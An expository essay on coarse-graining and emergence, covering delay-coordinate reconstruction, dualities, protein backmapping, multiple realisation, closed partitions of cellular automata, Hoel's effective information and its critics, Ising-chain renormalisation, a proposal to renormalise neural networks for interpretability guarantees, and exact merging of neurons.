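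The general method is delay reconstruction. The central question of *Delay-coordinate reconstruction and conditional-moment causal diagnostics in stochastic systems* (2026) is whether a finite list of past measurements can serve as coordinates for the unobserved state. Floris Takens answered this in 1981 for deterministic systems whose states form a smooth space. His theorem, as given in *On the regularity of time-delayed embeddings with self-intersections* (2025), is that k successive readings of one quantity generically determine the state if k is more than twice the number of dimensions. For a two-dimensional state, this means five readings, although two were enough in the example above.

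The word "generically" allows for exceptions. *Measure-Theoretic Time-Delay Embedding* (2024) defines it to mean that the working measurements form an open and dense set. A measurement that works still works after any small enough change, and some arbitrarily small change will fix one that fails. An exactly closed macro variable with fewer states than the micro theory is always an exception, because its later readings depend only on its first.

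Weighing the balls shows how delicate such exceptions are. Suppose they weigh 101, 102, 104 and 108 grams. A scale under the first urn that rounds to the nearest 100 grams gives only the count. A scale accurate to a gram identifies the arrangement. For example, 205 grams can only mean balls 1 and 3. The count hides the arrangement only because it treats every ball exactly the same, and a slightly different measurement would reveal the arrangement to an observer with good enough instruments.

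Duan, Zhang and Guo (2026), in *Wasserstein Geometry of Information Loss in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, stress that the conclusion of Takens's theorem is not guaranteed to hold for the particular measurement a scientist has. Taking more readings may not help. In the Rössler system, a standard three-variable model, they found that readings of one variable remained less informative than readings of another even after they increased the number of delays from three to six.

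Symmetry can leave the map without an inverse, as it does in the Lorenz equations, a simplified three-variable model of a heated fluid. Reversing the signs of the first two variables leaves the equations unchanged, so, as *Testing Dynamical System Variables for Reconstruction* (2018) notes, readings of the third variable can't determine those signs. The map from states to delayed readings is therefore two-to-one. Duan and colleagues point out that past readings can still fully determine future ones. The delayed readings then form a closed macro theory whose cells each contain a pair of states related by this symmetry, just as ignoring a symmetry produced closed levels in the urn. *Identification and Control of Symmetric Systems* reports that, near highly symmetric periodic motions, the state of most symmetric systems can't be reconstructed from a single output, however many delays one uses.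 Measuring several quantities at once solves this problem.

### One-to-one limits and dualities

Some maps between physical theories are one-to-one and so have an inverse. Carroll and Parola give the example of Newtonian mechanics as the low-speed limit of relativistic mechanics, which they consider a "somewhat trivial" example of emergence. Each relativistic position and momentum has exactly one Newtonian counterpart, and vice versa. The Newtonian limit of general relativity is different, because we can regard many relativistic states as sharing a Newtonian state and differing only in negligible amounts of gravitational radiation. So a map from one theory to a simpler one may or may not have an inverse.

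Dualities are a more striking case, in which a precise translation matches every state and quantity of one theory with a state and quantity of another, even though the two theories appear to describe different things. In AdS/CFT, the best-known proposed duality, a theory with gravity inside a region of spacetime is dual to a theory without gravity on the region's boundary. Some physicists conclude that gravity, or even space, emerges from the boundary theory.

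*Dualities in Physics* (2025) objects that one relation can't be both duality and emergence, because duality is symmetric and emergence is asymmetric. If the inside is dual to the boundary, the boundary is also dual to the inside. An exact duality therefore gives no reason to regard either theory as the micro theory.

The asymmetry returns if coarse-graining is involved. *Emergence in Holographic Scenarios for Gravity* (2015) suggests that an approximate duality could resemble the relation between thermodynamics and the mechanics of molecules, where thermodynamics emerges from the molecular description and not the other way round. *As Below, So Before* (2019) discusses another route, in which we coarse-grain a detailed boundary theory and then use a duality to translate the result into a theory with gravity. Only the coarse-graining step gives the combined relation a direction. Similarly,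 if we count the urn's balls and write the count in Roman numerals, we can convert the numerals back to the count but still can't recover the arrangement.

### Filling in plausible detail

Chemists regularly go from a coarse description back to a detailed one. Simulating every atom of a protein is slow, so they often simulate only one carbon atom from each amino acid and add the remaining atoms afterwards, a step called backmapping. *FlowBack-Adjoint* (Berlaga, Jones and Ferguson, 2025) describes backmapping as a one-to-many operation, so it is not an inverse of Φ. The usual aim is to generate a varied set of physically plausible structures, ideally with the right probabilities, rather than to recover the one structure that the coarse model came from.

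Hummerich, Bereau and Köthe (2025), in *Split-Flows*, represent the missing information with random numbers. They add enough of them to give the coarse description as many dimensions as the detailed one, and train a neural network to convert between the two. The pair (macrostate, random numbers) then corresponds one-to-one with the microstate. For the urn, this would mean supplementing a count of 2 with a number from 1 to 6 that specifies the arrangement. Recovering the original arrangement would require having kept that number along with the count, which amounts to keeping the microstate. Rolling a die to choose the number would only produce a guess.

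Hummerich and colleagues tested their method on chignolin, a small protein. The coarse model keeps 10 of its 77 atoms heavier than hydrogen. The reconstructed structures had almost exactly the right macrostate. When the researchers coarse-grained them again, the 10 atoms were typically within about 0.6 picometres of their correct positions, less than a hundredth of the length of a chemical bond. But the method did not recover the original microstate. Reconstructions of the same coarse structure differed from one another about four fifths as much as they differed from the original.

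Coarse-graining the result again is a common check, which *PHASE* (2026) also uses for another protein model. It tests whether Φ(S(y)) = y, but a wrong microstate can pass, as the guess 1100 for 0011 does. Comparing two methods gives a different kind of evidence. *Predicting protein structures at any folding stage from sequence* (2026) describes rebuilding each structure once with a neural network and once from a library of known fragments, then flagging the atomic detail for caution wherever the results disagree. Agreement suggests that the detail is typical of such structures, though both methods could miss an unusual one.

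Good backmapping relies on knowledge from outside the coarse description. The original FlowBack model learned only from known structures, and without a correction, about 3.7 per cent of its side chains came out as mirror images of the natural forms. Its designers could correct these because they knew which form living things use. Berlaga and colleagues then used a model of the forces between atoms to steer the network towards low-energy structures, which removed more than 98 per cent of the clashes between atoms. Both improvements drew on information from chemistry and the micro theory that the coarse structure did not contain.

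A more general way to fill in detail is the principle of maximum entropy, under which we choose the most spread-out probability distribution that fits what we know. If we know only that the count is 2, we give each of the six arrangements a probability of 1/6. This defines a function from macrostates to distributions, not to microstates. The distribution can also be wrong. In the biased urn, for example, it should not be uniform just after a count of 0, because ball 1 is the most likely to have moved.

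Hummerich and colleagues measured how wrong the uniform guess is for a molecule crossing a cell-like membrane. One side of the molecule attracts water and the other repels it. Their map keeps the molecule's depth and drops its tilt. In open water all tilts are about equally likely, so the uniform guess is nearly right. At the membrane's surface the molecule turns its water-repelling side inwards, and the uniform guess is least accurate. They call this error the "excess information loss". The name can be confusing because the loss is largest where the tilt is most predictable. Baez and colleagues' measure would be smallest there, since it counts the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the true distribution.

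### Multiple realisation and reduction

Philosophers encountered the many-to-one map in a debate about minds. Endicott's *Multiple Realizability* (2005) explains that the "multiplicity" is variability in the mechanisms and materials from which a type of thing can be made. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* gives the example of pain, which might be one type of physical state in a human and a different type in a Martian or a robot. One mental type would then correspond to many physical types.

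Rules, like states, can have multiple realisations. Six arrangements realise a count of 2, and the two micro rules above realise the same F. Similarly, two neural networks with different weights may carry out the same algorithm. If we merge two neurons into their sum, many pairs of activations fit each total.

Fodor and others took multiple realisation as evidence that psychology is not reducible to physics. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this conclusion assumes that a reduction must identify each mental type with a single physical type. *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience* (Butterfield, 2010) instead treats reduction as deduction that may use suitable definitions. We can define "a count of 2" as "1100 or 1010 or 1001 or 0110 or 0101 or 0011" and then deduce how the count behaves from the rule for moving balls. The length of the list doesn't make the deduction less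 valid.

Fodor objected to such lists because unlike physical states joined by "or" don't form a category that appears in the laws of physics. His objection is reasonable if we want a reduction to show what all the cases have in common. For the urn, we can answer this objection by replacing the list with a short formula, the sum of the digits, but nobody has such a formula for pain. In both cases, the objection is about how much the derivation explains, and it doesn't show that the physical facts fail to determine the higher-level ones.

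A macro theory still depends on its micro theory even though the map has no inverse, because E and Φ together determine F. Carroll and Parola point out that a computer could simulate the micro theory and then apply the map to find the macro behaviour. This calculation needs Φ as well as E, because the rule for moving balls doesn't include counting them. Butterfield argues that emergence, which he takes to be novel and robust behaviour, is logically independent of reduction, so a system can have both.

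### The direction of time is a separate matter

The lack of an inverse for Φ is different from irreversibility in time, such as spilled milk not returning to the jug. Φ relates two descriptions of the system at one moment, whereas irreversibility in time concerns whether E or F can run backwards. Atay and colleagues draw the consistency condition as a square, with time running horizontally and levels vertically. De Haro and other philosophers call relations between descriptions at one moment "synchronic" and relations between earlier and later states "diachronic".

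Either kind of irreversibility can occur without the other. If every ball changes urn at each step, repeating the step restores the original arrangement, so E is reversible, but the count still doesn't reveal the arrangement. Now suppose each step empties the first urn, and the macro description is the full arrangement. Φ is then the identity and loses nothing, but nobody can work out from 0000 where the balls were before.

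Applying a function such as Φ can only lower entropy or leave it unchanged, whereas under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system tends to increase over time. Baez and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem counterintuitive. Suppose the fair urn starts at 0000. One step later, four arrangements are equally likely, so the entropy of the arrangement has risen from 0 to 2 bits. The count is certainly 1, so describing that same moment by the count alone lowers the entropy from 2 bits to 0.

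The microstate may also contain information about the past that the macrostate lacks. Atay and colleagues treat this as information flowing between levels backwards in time, and measure it by I(Yₜ; Xₜ₊₁ | Yₜ₊₁). In the urn example where ball 1 always moves first from an empty start, finding ball 2 alone in the first urn shows that the previous count was not 0, while knowing only that the count is 1 leaves that possibility open. The count still has an exact macro rule, so a description can contain everything needed to predict its own future and still lack evidence about its past.

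Losing detail between levels can make a reversible process look irreversible. Imagine a row of 0s and 1s that extends endlessly in both directions from a fixed mark. At each step, the micro rule E moves the whole row one place to the left. E is reversible, since moving the row to the right undoes it. Let Φ keep only the digits to the right of the mark. The macro rule F then deletes the first of these digits and moves the rest one place to the left, and the consistency condition holds exactly. But F can't be reversed, because the deleted digit could have been a 0 or a 1. That digit is still in the full row, just to the left of the mark.

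## One micro theory, many possible macro theories

E and Φ together determine the macro rule F, but E alone does not determine Φ. Someone who knows exactly how a system evolves still has to choose which differences to ignore, and different choices can give different theories that are equally exact.

Suppose a dial has six positions, numbered 0 to 5, and moves forward one position at each step, returning to 0 after 5. One map records whether the position is odd or even, and its macro rule alternates between the two. Another map records the remainder when the position is divided by 3, and its macro rule cycles through 0, 1 and 2. Both maps satisfy the consistency condition exactly, and the micro rule gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Neither map is coarser than the other, because only the first distinguishes position 0 from position 3, and only the second distinguishes position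 0 from position 2.

The micro rule excludes most maps. Of the 203 ways to partition six positions, only four are closed: these two, the identity and the constant map. Grouping 0, 1 and 2 together, for example, fails because the dial moves out of the group from 2 but stays in it from 0 or 1. In larger systems, the closed partitions form the lattice of closed levels that Rosas and colleagues describe.

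### Finding closed descriptions by splitting and merging

For a small system, we can test every partition. This soon becomes impractical, since eight states already have 4,140 partitions and sixteen have about ten billion. Partition refinement avoids most of the work by starting from a question that someone wants the macro theory to answer:

1. Put microstates in the same cell if they give the same answer to the question.
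2. For each microstate, calculate the probability of moving into each current cell.
3. Wherever microstates in one cell have different probabilities, split the cell into groups that agree.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new cells until nothing splits.

Suppose we want to know when the dial is at a multiple of 3. The starting cells are {0, 3} and {1, 2, 4, 5}. Positions 2 and 5 lead to a multiple of 3 at the next step, while 1 and 4 do not, so the larger cell splits into {1, 4} and {2, 5}. Each of the three cells now moves as a whole, which gives us the remainder map. If we ask instead when the dial is at 0, each pass separates only one more position from the rest, until all six are in cells of their own, so no closed description simpler than the micro theory is enough to answer that question.

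The same procedure works for random rules. For the urn where the person picks ball 1 half the time, we can start with the count. One pass produces the eight macrostates that worked for this urn earlier, and a second pass changes nothing.

Refinement always finds the coarsest closed partition that answers the question. If two microstates share a cell in any other closed partition that answers it, they give the same answer, so refinement starts with them in the same cell. Because that other partition is closed, they also have the same chance of moving into each of its cells. As long as refinement's current cells are unions of those cells, the two microstates have the same chance of moving into each current cell too, so step 3 never separates them.

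The procedure has to examine every microstate, which is impossible for a large neural network. It also splits cells over tiny differences, such as that between 0.24 and 0.28 in the slightly biased urn. Allowing a tolerance helps, but then the answer may not be unique. With a tolerance of 0.02, a microstate with probability 0.26 could share a cell with one at 0.24 or one at 0.28, but not with both.

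We can also work in the other direction, by merging two microstates and then making any further merges needed for consistency. The first merge determines which macro theory we reach. On the dial, merging 0 with 3 forces 1 to merge with 4 and 2 with 5, which gives the remainder map. Merging 0 with 2 gives the odd-even map, and merging 0 with 1 forces every state into one cell.

### A search through 256 cellular automata

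In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld used merging in a systematic search for macro theories. They studied elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each contain 0 or 1. All the cells update together, and each cell's new value depends only on its old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

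Some of these rules soon settle into a fixed or repeating pattern, and others produce patterns that look random. Stephen Wolfram conjectured that most of the complicated ones are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can find the state after a million steps much faster than running all million.

Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of N cells and looked for a map that replaces each block with a single symbol. They used the same map for every block, and one macro step stood for N micro steps. The macro rule had to be a cellular automaton in which each new symbol depends only on the old symbol and its two neighbours. For every starting row, it had to give exactly the same symbols as running the micro rule and then applying the map.

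They searched in two ways. For blocks of up to four cells, they tried every map onto the symbols 0 and 1 except the constant ones (65,534 maps for blocks of four). They also tried merging each pair of possible blocks, along with any further merges this forced. The merging search keeps as much detail as possible, so it often gives macro rules with many symbols. For any given block size, it finds a valid map if one exists.

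Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 exceptions are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the versions of these that swap left with right or 0 with 1. They suspect that larger blocks would work for these rules too, and that limited computing power was the only obstacle.

Rule 146 is one of the successes. It produces seemingly random patterns, but it has a very simple macro theory for blocks of three cells. A block counts as 1 if all three cells are 1, and as 0 otherwise. Under rule 146, three adjacent 1s can arise only from five adjacent 1s one step earlier, and so only from nine adjacent 1s three steps earlier. A block is therefore 1 exactly when it and both its neighbours were 1 three steps earlier. This is rule 128, under which every stretch of 1s shrinks steadily from both ends. Changing one cell of the original row can cause differences that spread without limit,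 but the blocks evolve exactly as before if the change leaves every block's symbol the same.

Rule 110 can carry out any computation, which makes it irreducible, yet it has an exact and perfectly predictable macro theory. The rule never produces the sequence 01010, so a map can send that block to 1 and every other block of five to 0. From the first macro step on, every symbol is 0. We learn almost nothing from this theory about what rule 110 does, so the figure of 240 includes theories that aren't useful.

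Irreducible systems can have more informative macro theories. Israeli and Goldenfeld construct such a system in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* by giving each cell a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. The whole system is irreducible, but a map that keeps only the digits gives a predictable theory. The example is artificial, since the letters and digits never interact, but it proves that a system can be unpredictable in full detail and still predictable in some respects. Israeli and Goldenfeld had no proof that rule 146, a more natural example, is irreducible.

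The success rate is high partly because the rules for blocks of cells are far more regular than random rules. The rule for pairs of cells has four symbols, but a table of only eight entries generates it. With blocks of two cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld could map about a third of the elementary rules onto two symbols. When they generated four-symbol rules at random, only about one in 16 million had such a map. Their experiments suggest that almost every cellular automaton has some coarse-graining at a large enough scale, though they have not proved this.

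They often found several valid maps for one rule, and concluded that the choice of a macro theory is partly objective and partly subjective. The system determines which maps are valid, and the investigator picks among them, perhaps for what they help predict. In Rule 184, a simple model of traffic, each 1 is a car that moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. Counting the cars in each pair of cells gives an exact macro theory with three symbols, which correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and a jam. Someone who wants to predict traffic jams has a good reason to choose this map.

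### Simplicity, locality and predictive value

One reason to prefer a simple map is that a complicated one can itself do the computation that the macro theory is supposed to describe. Suppose a program passes through a million memory states in a scrambled order and then returns to the first. If we label the states alternately 0 and 1 along this cycle, the macro rule is just "switch label". But finding the label of a given state may require running the program until it reaches a state whose label we know. Carroll and Parola measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that computes Φ. This measure does not exclude the map, because the instruction to run the program and count the steps is short. A limit on the time needed to compute Φ would exclude it.

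Another criterion is locality. A local map computes each macro variable from a small group of neighbouring micro variables, as the block maps for cellular automata do. If the macro rule is local too, we can predict one part of the system without tracking all the others. But requiring locality can exclude good theories. For example, each of the overlaps that summarise a Hopfield network depends on every neuron, yet together they determine the probabilities for the network's next state.

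Predictive value depends on what someone wants to predict. The urn's odd-even map is exact but doesn't help predict how the balls will spread. Liu and Zhang build this dependence into their definition of emergence, which requires a coarse-graining to improve a property the investigator has specified. They illustrate it with two networks of 450 nodes, each reduced to nine communities. The reduction made one network more efficient, more densely connected and more clustered, but lowered all three measures in the other. They add that several maps may tie for the best score on a chosen property, and that even the best may not improve on the micro description.

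### Effective information

Erik Hoel and colleagues proposed a more general criterion in 2013, which uses only the transition probabilities. To calculate a description's effective information, set the system to each of its n states equally often and measure how much the chosen state reveals about the next one. *Causal Emergence* (2022), a critique by researchers at the California Institute of Technology, gives the formula in this form:

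EI = (1/n) Σₓ D(P(· | x) ‖ P̄).

Here P(· | x) is the list of probabilities of the next state after someone sets the system to x, and P̄ is the average of these lists over all n states. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log₂(p/q), which measures how far a list p is from a list q. EI is high if different states have reliably different effects. In Hoel's original theory, causal emergence occurs when some macro description has higher EI than the micro one.

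Suppose a system has eight states. States 1 to 7 all lead to state 1, and state 8 leads to itself. If we start the system in each of the eight states equally often, the next state is state 1 with probability 7/8 and state 8 with probability 1/8, so EI is about 0.54 bits. If we merge states 1 to 7 into a macrostate A and call state 8 B, then A leads to A and B leads to B. Starting in A and B equally often gives an EI of 1 bit, so the macro description appears to contain more causal information than the micro description.

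This example comes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's 2017 post *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, in which he argued that the gain is only "a normalization issue". The micro and macro calculations use different experiments. Choosing equally among the eight microstates means choosing A seven times as often as B, and the macro description then also has 0.54 bits. If we instead choose state 8 half the time and split the other half among states 1 to 7, both descriptions have 1 bit. Whenever the two experiments match, the microstate is at least as informative as the macrostate, because anyone who knows the microstate can work out the macrostate.

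In *A Primer on Causal Emergence*, Hoel attributed this criticism to a misunderstanding of the theory. His *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) defends treating the states of each description equally. To find out whether a light switch controls a bulb, we compare "up" with "down" without weighting them by the number of atoms involved. This is a good reason to test A and B equally often. But it does not justify comparing the result with a micro experiment that tests B much less often, so Aaronson's objection to the original comparison stands.

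The 2025 paper also revises the theory, which now scores a description by its determinism minus its degeneracy:

determinism = 1 − H(next state | current state)/log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − H(next state)/log₂ n.

Determinism is high if each state has a predictable effect, and degeneracy is high if many states have the same effect. The resulting score, CP (for "causal primitives"), equals EI divided by log₂ n when all states are equally likely. In the eight-state example, CP rises from 0.18 for the microstates to 1 for A and B.

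Hoel says that the revised theory can detect emergence without assuming equally likely states at each level. This is true in the example, where CP still rises from 0.18 to 0.54 if A is seven times as likely as B. But both descriptions then carry 0.54 bits, so CP rises only because the formula divides by log₂ 8 = 3 for the microstates and by log₂ 2 = 1 for the macrostates.

Hoel gives another version of the score, without dividing by log₂ n. It adds the average sufficiency of causes (how likely an effect is given its cause) to their average necessity (how unlikely the effect would be without that cause), then subtracts 1. This score rises from 0.25 to 1, even with matching probabilities. None of states 1 to 7 is necessary for reaching state 1, because the other six lead there too, but A is necessary for reaching A. This real difference between the descriptions helps explain why we often prefer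 to give causes at the higher level, but it does not mean that the macrostate predicts anything that the microstate cannot.

### Does effective information respect the consistency condition?

*Causal Emergence* also objects that Hoel's original theory can merge microstates that have different effects, because it defines an intervention on a macrostate as an equal mixture of interventions on its microstates. For example, if one microstate in a macrostate keeps an animal alive and another kills it, the average effect matches neither outcome.

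Choosing the description with the highest effective information (EI) can conflict with the consistency condition, as a modified eight-state system shows. States 2 to 7 each lead to a random one of states 1 to 7, and state 8 leads to itself. State 1 has a 10 per cent chance of moving to state 8 and otherwise leads to a random one of states 1 to 7. The micro description has an EI of about 0.52 bits. Keeping state 1 separate and merging states 2 to 7 gives a closed description with three macrostates and an EI of 0.79 bits. Merging states 1 to 7 gives a higher EI of 0.95 bits, but this description violates the consistency condition because the chance of leaving the merged cell is 10 per cent from state 1 and zero from the others.

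Hoel's 2025 paper avoids the problem by discarding inconsistent descriptions before scoring the rest. Jansma and Hoel dropped the consistency requirement in *Engineering Emergence* (2025). They said it made no significant difference to their results, but they did not publish the comparison.

Hoel also complained that his original theory selected only one scale. As he notes in *I figured out how to engineer emergence*, engineers can usefully describe a computer as logic gates, as machine code or as an operating system. The 2025 theory, published in a journal as *Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel, 2026), follows a path of increasingly coarse descriptions and records how much CP rises at each step. Jansma and Hoel extend this to all possible partitions. They credit a description only with the amount by which its CP exceeds that of every finer description below it. In a five-state example,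 only a handful of the 52 partitions add anything, and the largest contribution comes from the intuitive grouping into a starting state, a two-state cycle and two end states. So far they have applied the method only to small systems, with at most 40 states.

The two scores can rank descriptions in opposite orders, as these closed descriptions of the fair four-ball urn show:

| Description | States | EI (bits) | CP |
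|---|---|---|---|
| Full arrangement | 16 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Count | 5 | 1.47 | 0.63 |
| Whether the count is odd or even | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Position of ball 1 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

EI is highest for the full arrangement and CP for the odd-even map. Neither is highest for the count, which the Ehrenfests needed to explain how a gas spreads. A score based only on transition probabilities cannot reflect what the theory is for.

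### Renormalisation

Renormalisation is a method from physics that produces a series of descriptions. Each step removes some fine detail and rewrites what remains in the same form, so that the step can be repeated. Physicists track how the numbers in the theory, called couplings, change from one step to the next.

The Ising chain is a simple example. It is a row of atomic magnets, or spins, each of which points up (+1) or down (−1). With no external magnetic field, the probability of an arrangement of spins is proportional to

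exp[K(s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + s₃s₄ + …)].

A positive coupling K makes neighbouring spins tend to agree, and lowering the temperature raises K. Suppose we stop recording every second spin, starting with s₂. To find the probabilities for s₁ and s₃ alone, we add up the two possible values of s₂. The total weight is e²ᴷ + e⁻²ᴷ = 2 cosh 2K if s₁ and s₃ agree, and 2 if they differ. A direct coupling K′ between s₁ and s₃ would make agreement e²ᴷ′ times as likely as disagreement, all else being equal, so e²ᴷ′ = cosh 2K and

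K′ = ½ ln cosh 2K.

The remaining spins therefore form another Ising chain with a weaker coupling. If K starts at 1, repeating the step reduces it to about 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01. After a few steps the remaining spins are almost independent, so spins far apart in the original chain have almost no influence on each other.

This calculation preserves the statistics of the chain in equilibrium. For K = 1, the average of s₁s₃ is 0.58 in both the original chain and the new one. The calculation does not preserve a time evolution, because it contains no rule E for how spins change, and many such rules lead to the same equilibrium. If each spin's chance of flipping depends on its immediate neighbours, the remaining spins generally have no closed rule, because their neighbours are the spins we removed. By contrast, the maps in the cellular automaton search preserve the evolution exactly.

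We can also invert the formula to get K = ½ arcosh(e²ᴷ′). This recovers the coupling but not the missing spins. If s₁ and s₃ differ, for instance, s₂ is equally likely to be up or down. Even recovering the coupling requires knowing what kind of model we started with. A K′ of 0.66 could also come from K = −1, where neighbours tend to disagree, or from a chain with K = 1.20 after removing two of every three spins.

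The choice of which detail to remove matters here too. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, note that removing spins in this way from a two-dimensional Ising model gives an exact description, but one that couples distant spins. Dropping these couplings makes the description local again but no longer exact.

Physicists call a coupling relevant if it grows under repeated coarse-graining and irrelevant if it shrinks, as K does in the chain. If only a few couplings are relevant, many different micro theories lead to the same large-scale behaviour. This is called universality, and it is a form of multiple realisation in which we can explain mathematically why the differences between the micro theories stop mattering.

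### A proposal to renormalise neural networks

Greenspan and colleagues propose using renormalisation to find the levels at which to describe a neural network. The user would supply a set of features, a scale for ordering them from coarse to fine, and the behaviours to preserve, with a permitted error for each. The method would return a smaller set of features, ranked by their importance to those behaviours, and an upper bound on how much the discarded detail could affect the behaviours.

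This limit is the main attraction for AI safety. Greenspan and colleagues want to guarantee that changing only the discarded detail can't alter a chosen behaviour by more than some small amount. Like the closure error δ, and unlike an average error, such a guarantee would cover rare cases, so it could rule out dangerous behaviour hidden in detail that an interpretability tool ignores. It would apply only to the behaviours that someone had thought to include.

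Greenspan and colleagues propose a research programme, and the method does not yet exist. They call for a toy model showing how a network organises features at different scales and a general tool for extracting those scales from real networks, but leave both for future work.

The most firmly established results are about idealised networks. Kernels are functions that measure how similarly a network treats two inputs, and they fully determine the network's behaviour when its layers are infinitely wide and the scaling is suitable. Researchers can then rank patterns in the data by how quickly the network learns them, and discard the slowest. Greenspan and colleagues want to know how much of this carries over to realistic networks.

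Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, are one of their clearest examples of something like renormalisation in a working system. The noise level acts as a scale, since an image's overall composition survives much more noise than its fine texture does. Even here the match is inexact because a diffusion model learns to reverse the noise, whereas renormalisation in physics follows an equilibrium system as the scale of description changes.

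Language models have no such obvious scale. One candidate is length of text, since a topic can last for pages while grammar operates within a sentence. Another is the ordering of patterns that a kernel provides, which may not match the ordering by length. The size of a sparse autoencoder sets a third, so researchers can get competing dictionaries of features for the same network. Greenspan and colleagues do not expect a single correct scheme. They also acknowledge that nobody knows which parts of a network should count as neighbours, or what should replace the rescaling step, which in physics relies on units of measurement.

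A proposed scheme can at least be tested by removing the components it treats as unimportant. If this changes the behaviour the scheme was meant to preserve, the scale, the cutoff or the measure of importance is wrong. Physicists also know of "dangerously irrelevant" quantities, which shrink at every step of coarse-graining but still have a decisive effect on large-scale behaviour. Ranking features by how fast they shrink would therefore not guarantee that the fastest-shrinking ones can be ignored.

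## Neurons: exact merging, pruning and what a single unit does

To apply the consistency condition to a neural network, we have to decide what counts as a state and what counts as a step. A step can be one layer, one token of text or one training update. A simpler description that works for one kind of step can fail for another.

If a step is one layer, as in the earlier description of a transformer, Φ usually changes from step to step because each layer has its own weights. This again raises the risk that the maps do the computation and the macro rule only relabels it. The risk is small if the maps only copy or add activations.

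A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one and adds it to the text. If each token is one step, the state is the whole text so far, because with the weights fixed the text determines these probabilities, but the last token alone doesn't. Suppose a macro description records only whether a text is in English or French. It is strongly lumpable only if every English text has the same chance of switching to French at the next token. An English text that ends "as they say in Paris" is more likely to switch than a shopping list, so this description is not strongly lumpable.

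If a step is one training update, the state is the full set of weights, plus any running averages the training method keeps. In this case, E adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on its training data.

### Closed descriptions of training

In *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) work out when an exact theory can predict the course of training from a few numbers instead of billions of weights.

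Their smallest example is a network with two positive weights, a and w, and the output u = aw. The target output is 2. Training moves each weight in the direction that reduces the squared error, so that

rate of change of u = (2 − u)(a² + w²).

The weights (a, w) = (1, 1) and (2, 1/2) both give an output u of 1, but the output then rises at rates of 2 and 4.25 respectively. There is therefore no macro rule for the output alone. Adding K = a² + w² to the description fixes this, because K changes at the rate 4u(2 − u), which depends only on u. But the description then has two numbers, as many as the original weights, and the only information it leaves out is which weight is which.

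In larger networks, a matrix called the learning operator replaces K. It converts the slope of the loss (the measure of error) into the speed at which each output changes. Wang and colleagues prove that the outputs have a closed rule for every loss exactly when all weight settings with the same outputs also have the same learning operator. Their second theorem, which covers other smooth macro variables, is the continuous-time version of the earlier test. It requires the variables to change at the same rate for every weight setting in a cell.

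They tested the theory on a network with 240 ReLU neurons, which replace negative numbers with zero. Each neuron has an input weight w, an added constant b (its bias) and an output weight a, so there are 720 numbers to train. With three training inputs, the neurons fell into three groups according to which inputs switched them on. For each group, the macro theory keeps the averages of aw, ab, wb, a² + w² and a² + b², for 15 numbers in all.

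These averages form a closed theory because every neuron in a group receives the same two training signals, p and q, which depend only on the network's current errors. For example, the average of aw changes at a rate of p times the average of a² + w², plus q times the average of wb. The other four rates also depend only on p, q and the five averages. The averages also determine the network's outputs on the training inputs, and therefore its errors.

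The 15-number theory matched the full network's outputs to within about 10⁻¹³. A common approximation, which holds the learning operator fixed, drifted away from the network's outputs. The same closed rule applies at any width, so 15 numbers replace 5,760 in a network of 1,920 neurons.

However, the rule is exact only while no neuron switches on or off for any training input, and Wang and colleagues checked that none did during the test. The 15 numbers also predict outputs only for the three training inputs. For networks of this form whose neurons switch on at different points, Wang and colleagues prove that a smooth macro theory that predicts the output for every input needs at least two numbers per neuron, which would be 480 here. They don't claim that five averages are enough for smooth activation functions such as SiLU, which many language models use.

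### Merging neurons exactly

When the weights are fixed and a step is one layer, we can sometimes merge neurons without changing the output. Suppose two ReLU neurons have the same incoming weights and bias, so they always have the same activation, z. If their outgoing weights to a neuron in the next layer are 3 and 5, that neuron receives 3z + 5z = 8z from them. A single neuron with the same activation and an outgoing weight of 8 would have the same effect.

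We can't recover the original weights from the 8. They could have been 1 and 7, or 10 and −2, or there could have been three neurons instead of two. But the merge loses no information about the activations, because anyone who knows z and the original network can work out what both neurons were doing. The lost information is about the micro rule, which we also couldn't recover when different ways of moving balls gave the same rule for the count.

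*Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) gives a general condition for such merges. The method divides each layer's neurons into groups. Neurons may share a group if they have the same activation function, the same bias and the same total incoming weight from each group in the previous layer. The merged neuron takes these totals as its incoming weights. The condition resembles strong lumpability, but it sums the weights coming from a group instead of the probabilities of moving into a cell.

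Neurons with different incoming weights can therefore merge if their sources have already merged. In one of Prabhakar's examples, two neurons receive signals from the same merged pair. One has incoming weights of 1 and 3, and the other has weights of 2 and 2. Since both sources have the same activation z, each neuron receives 4z.

Prabhakar proves that the square commutes for every layer, but defines Φ only for states in which merged neurons have equal activations. A network that starts in this domain stays there unless someone intervenes, and it always starts there if each input stays in its own group. An intervention can take the network outside the domain by making the activations of merged neurons unequal. In the first example, if z is 3, the next neuron receives 24, but setting the second neuron to 0 reduces this to 9.

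We could extend the map by defining the merged activation as (3z₁ + 5z₂)/8, which is 1.125 here and correctly gives the first receiving neuron 8 × 1.125 = 9. But a second receiving neuron with a weight of 1 from each of the pair should receive 3 + 0 = 3. The merged network gives it 2 × 1.125 = 2.25, because one number can't replace two unequal activations for both receivers.

Training also breaks the merge. If the pair feeds a single output, an update changes each neuron's incoming weights in proportion to its outgoing weight. The second neuron's incoming weights therefore change 5/3 as much as the first's, so the two neurons are no longer duplicates after one update.

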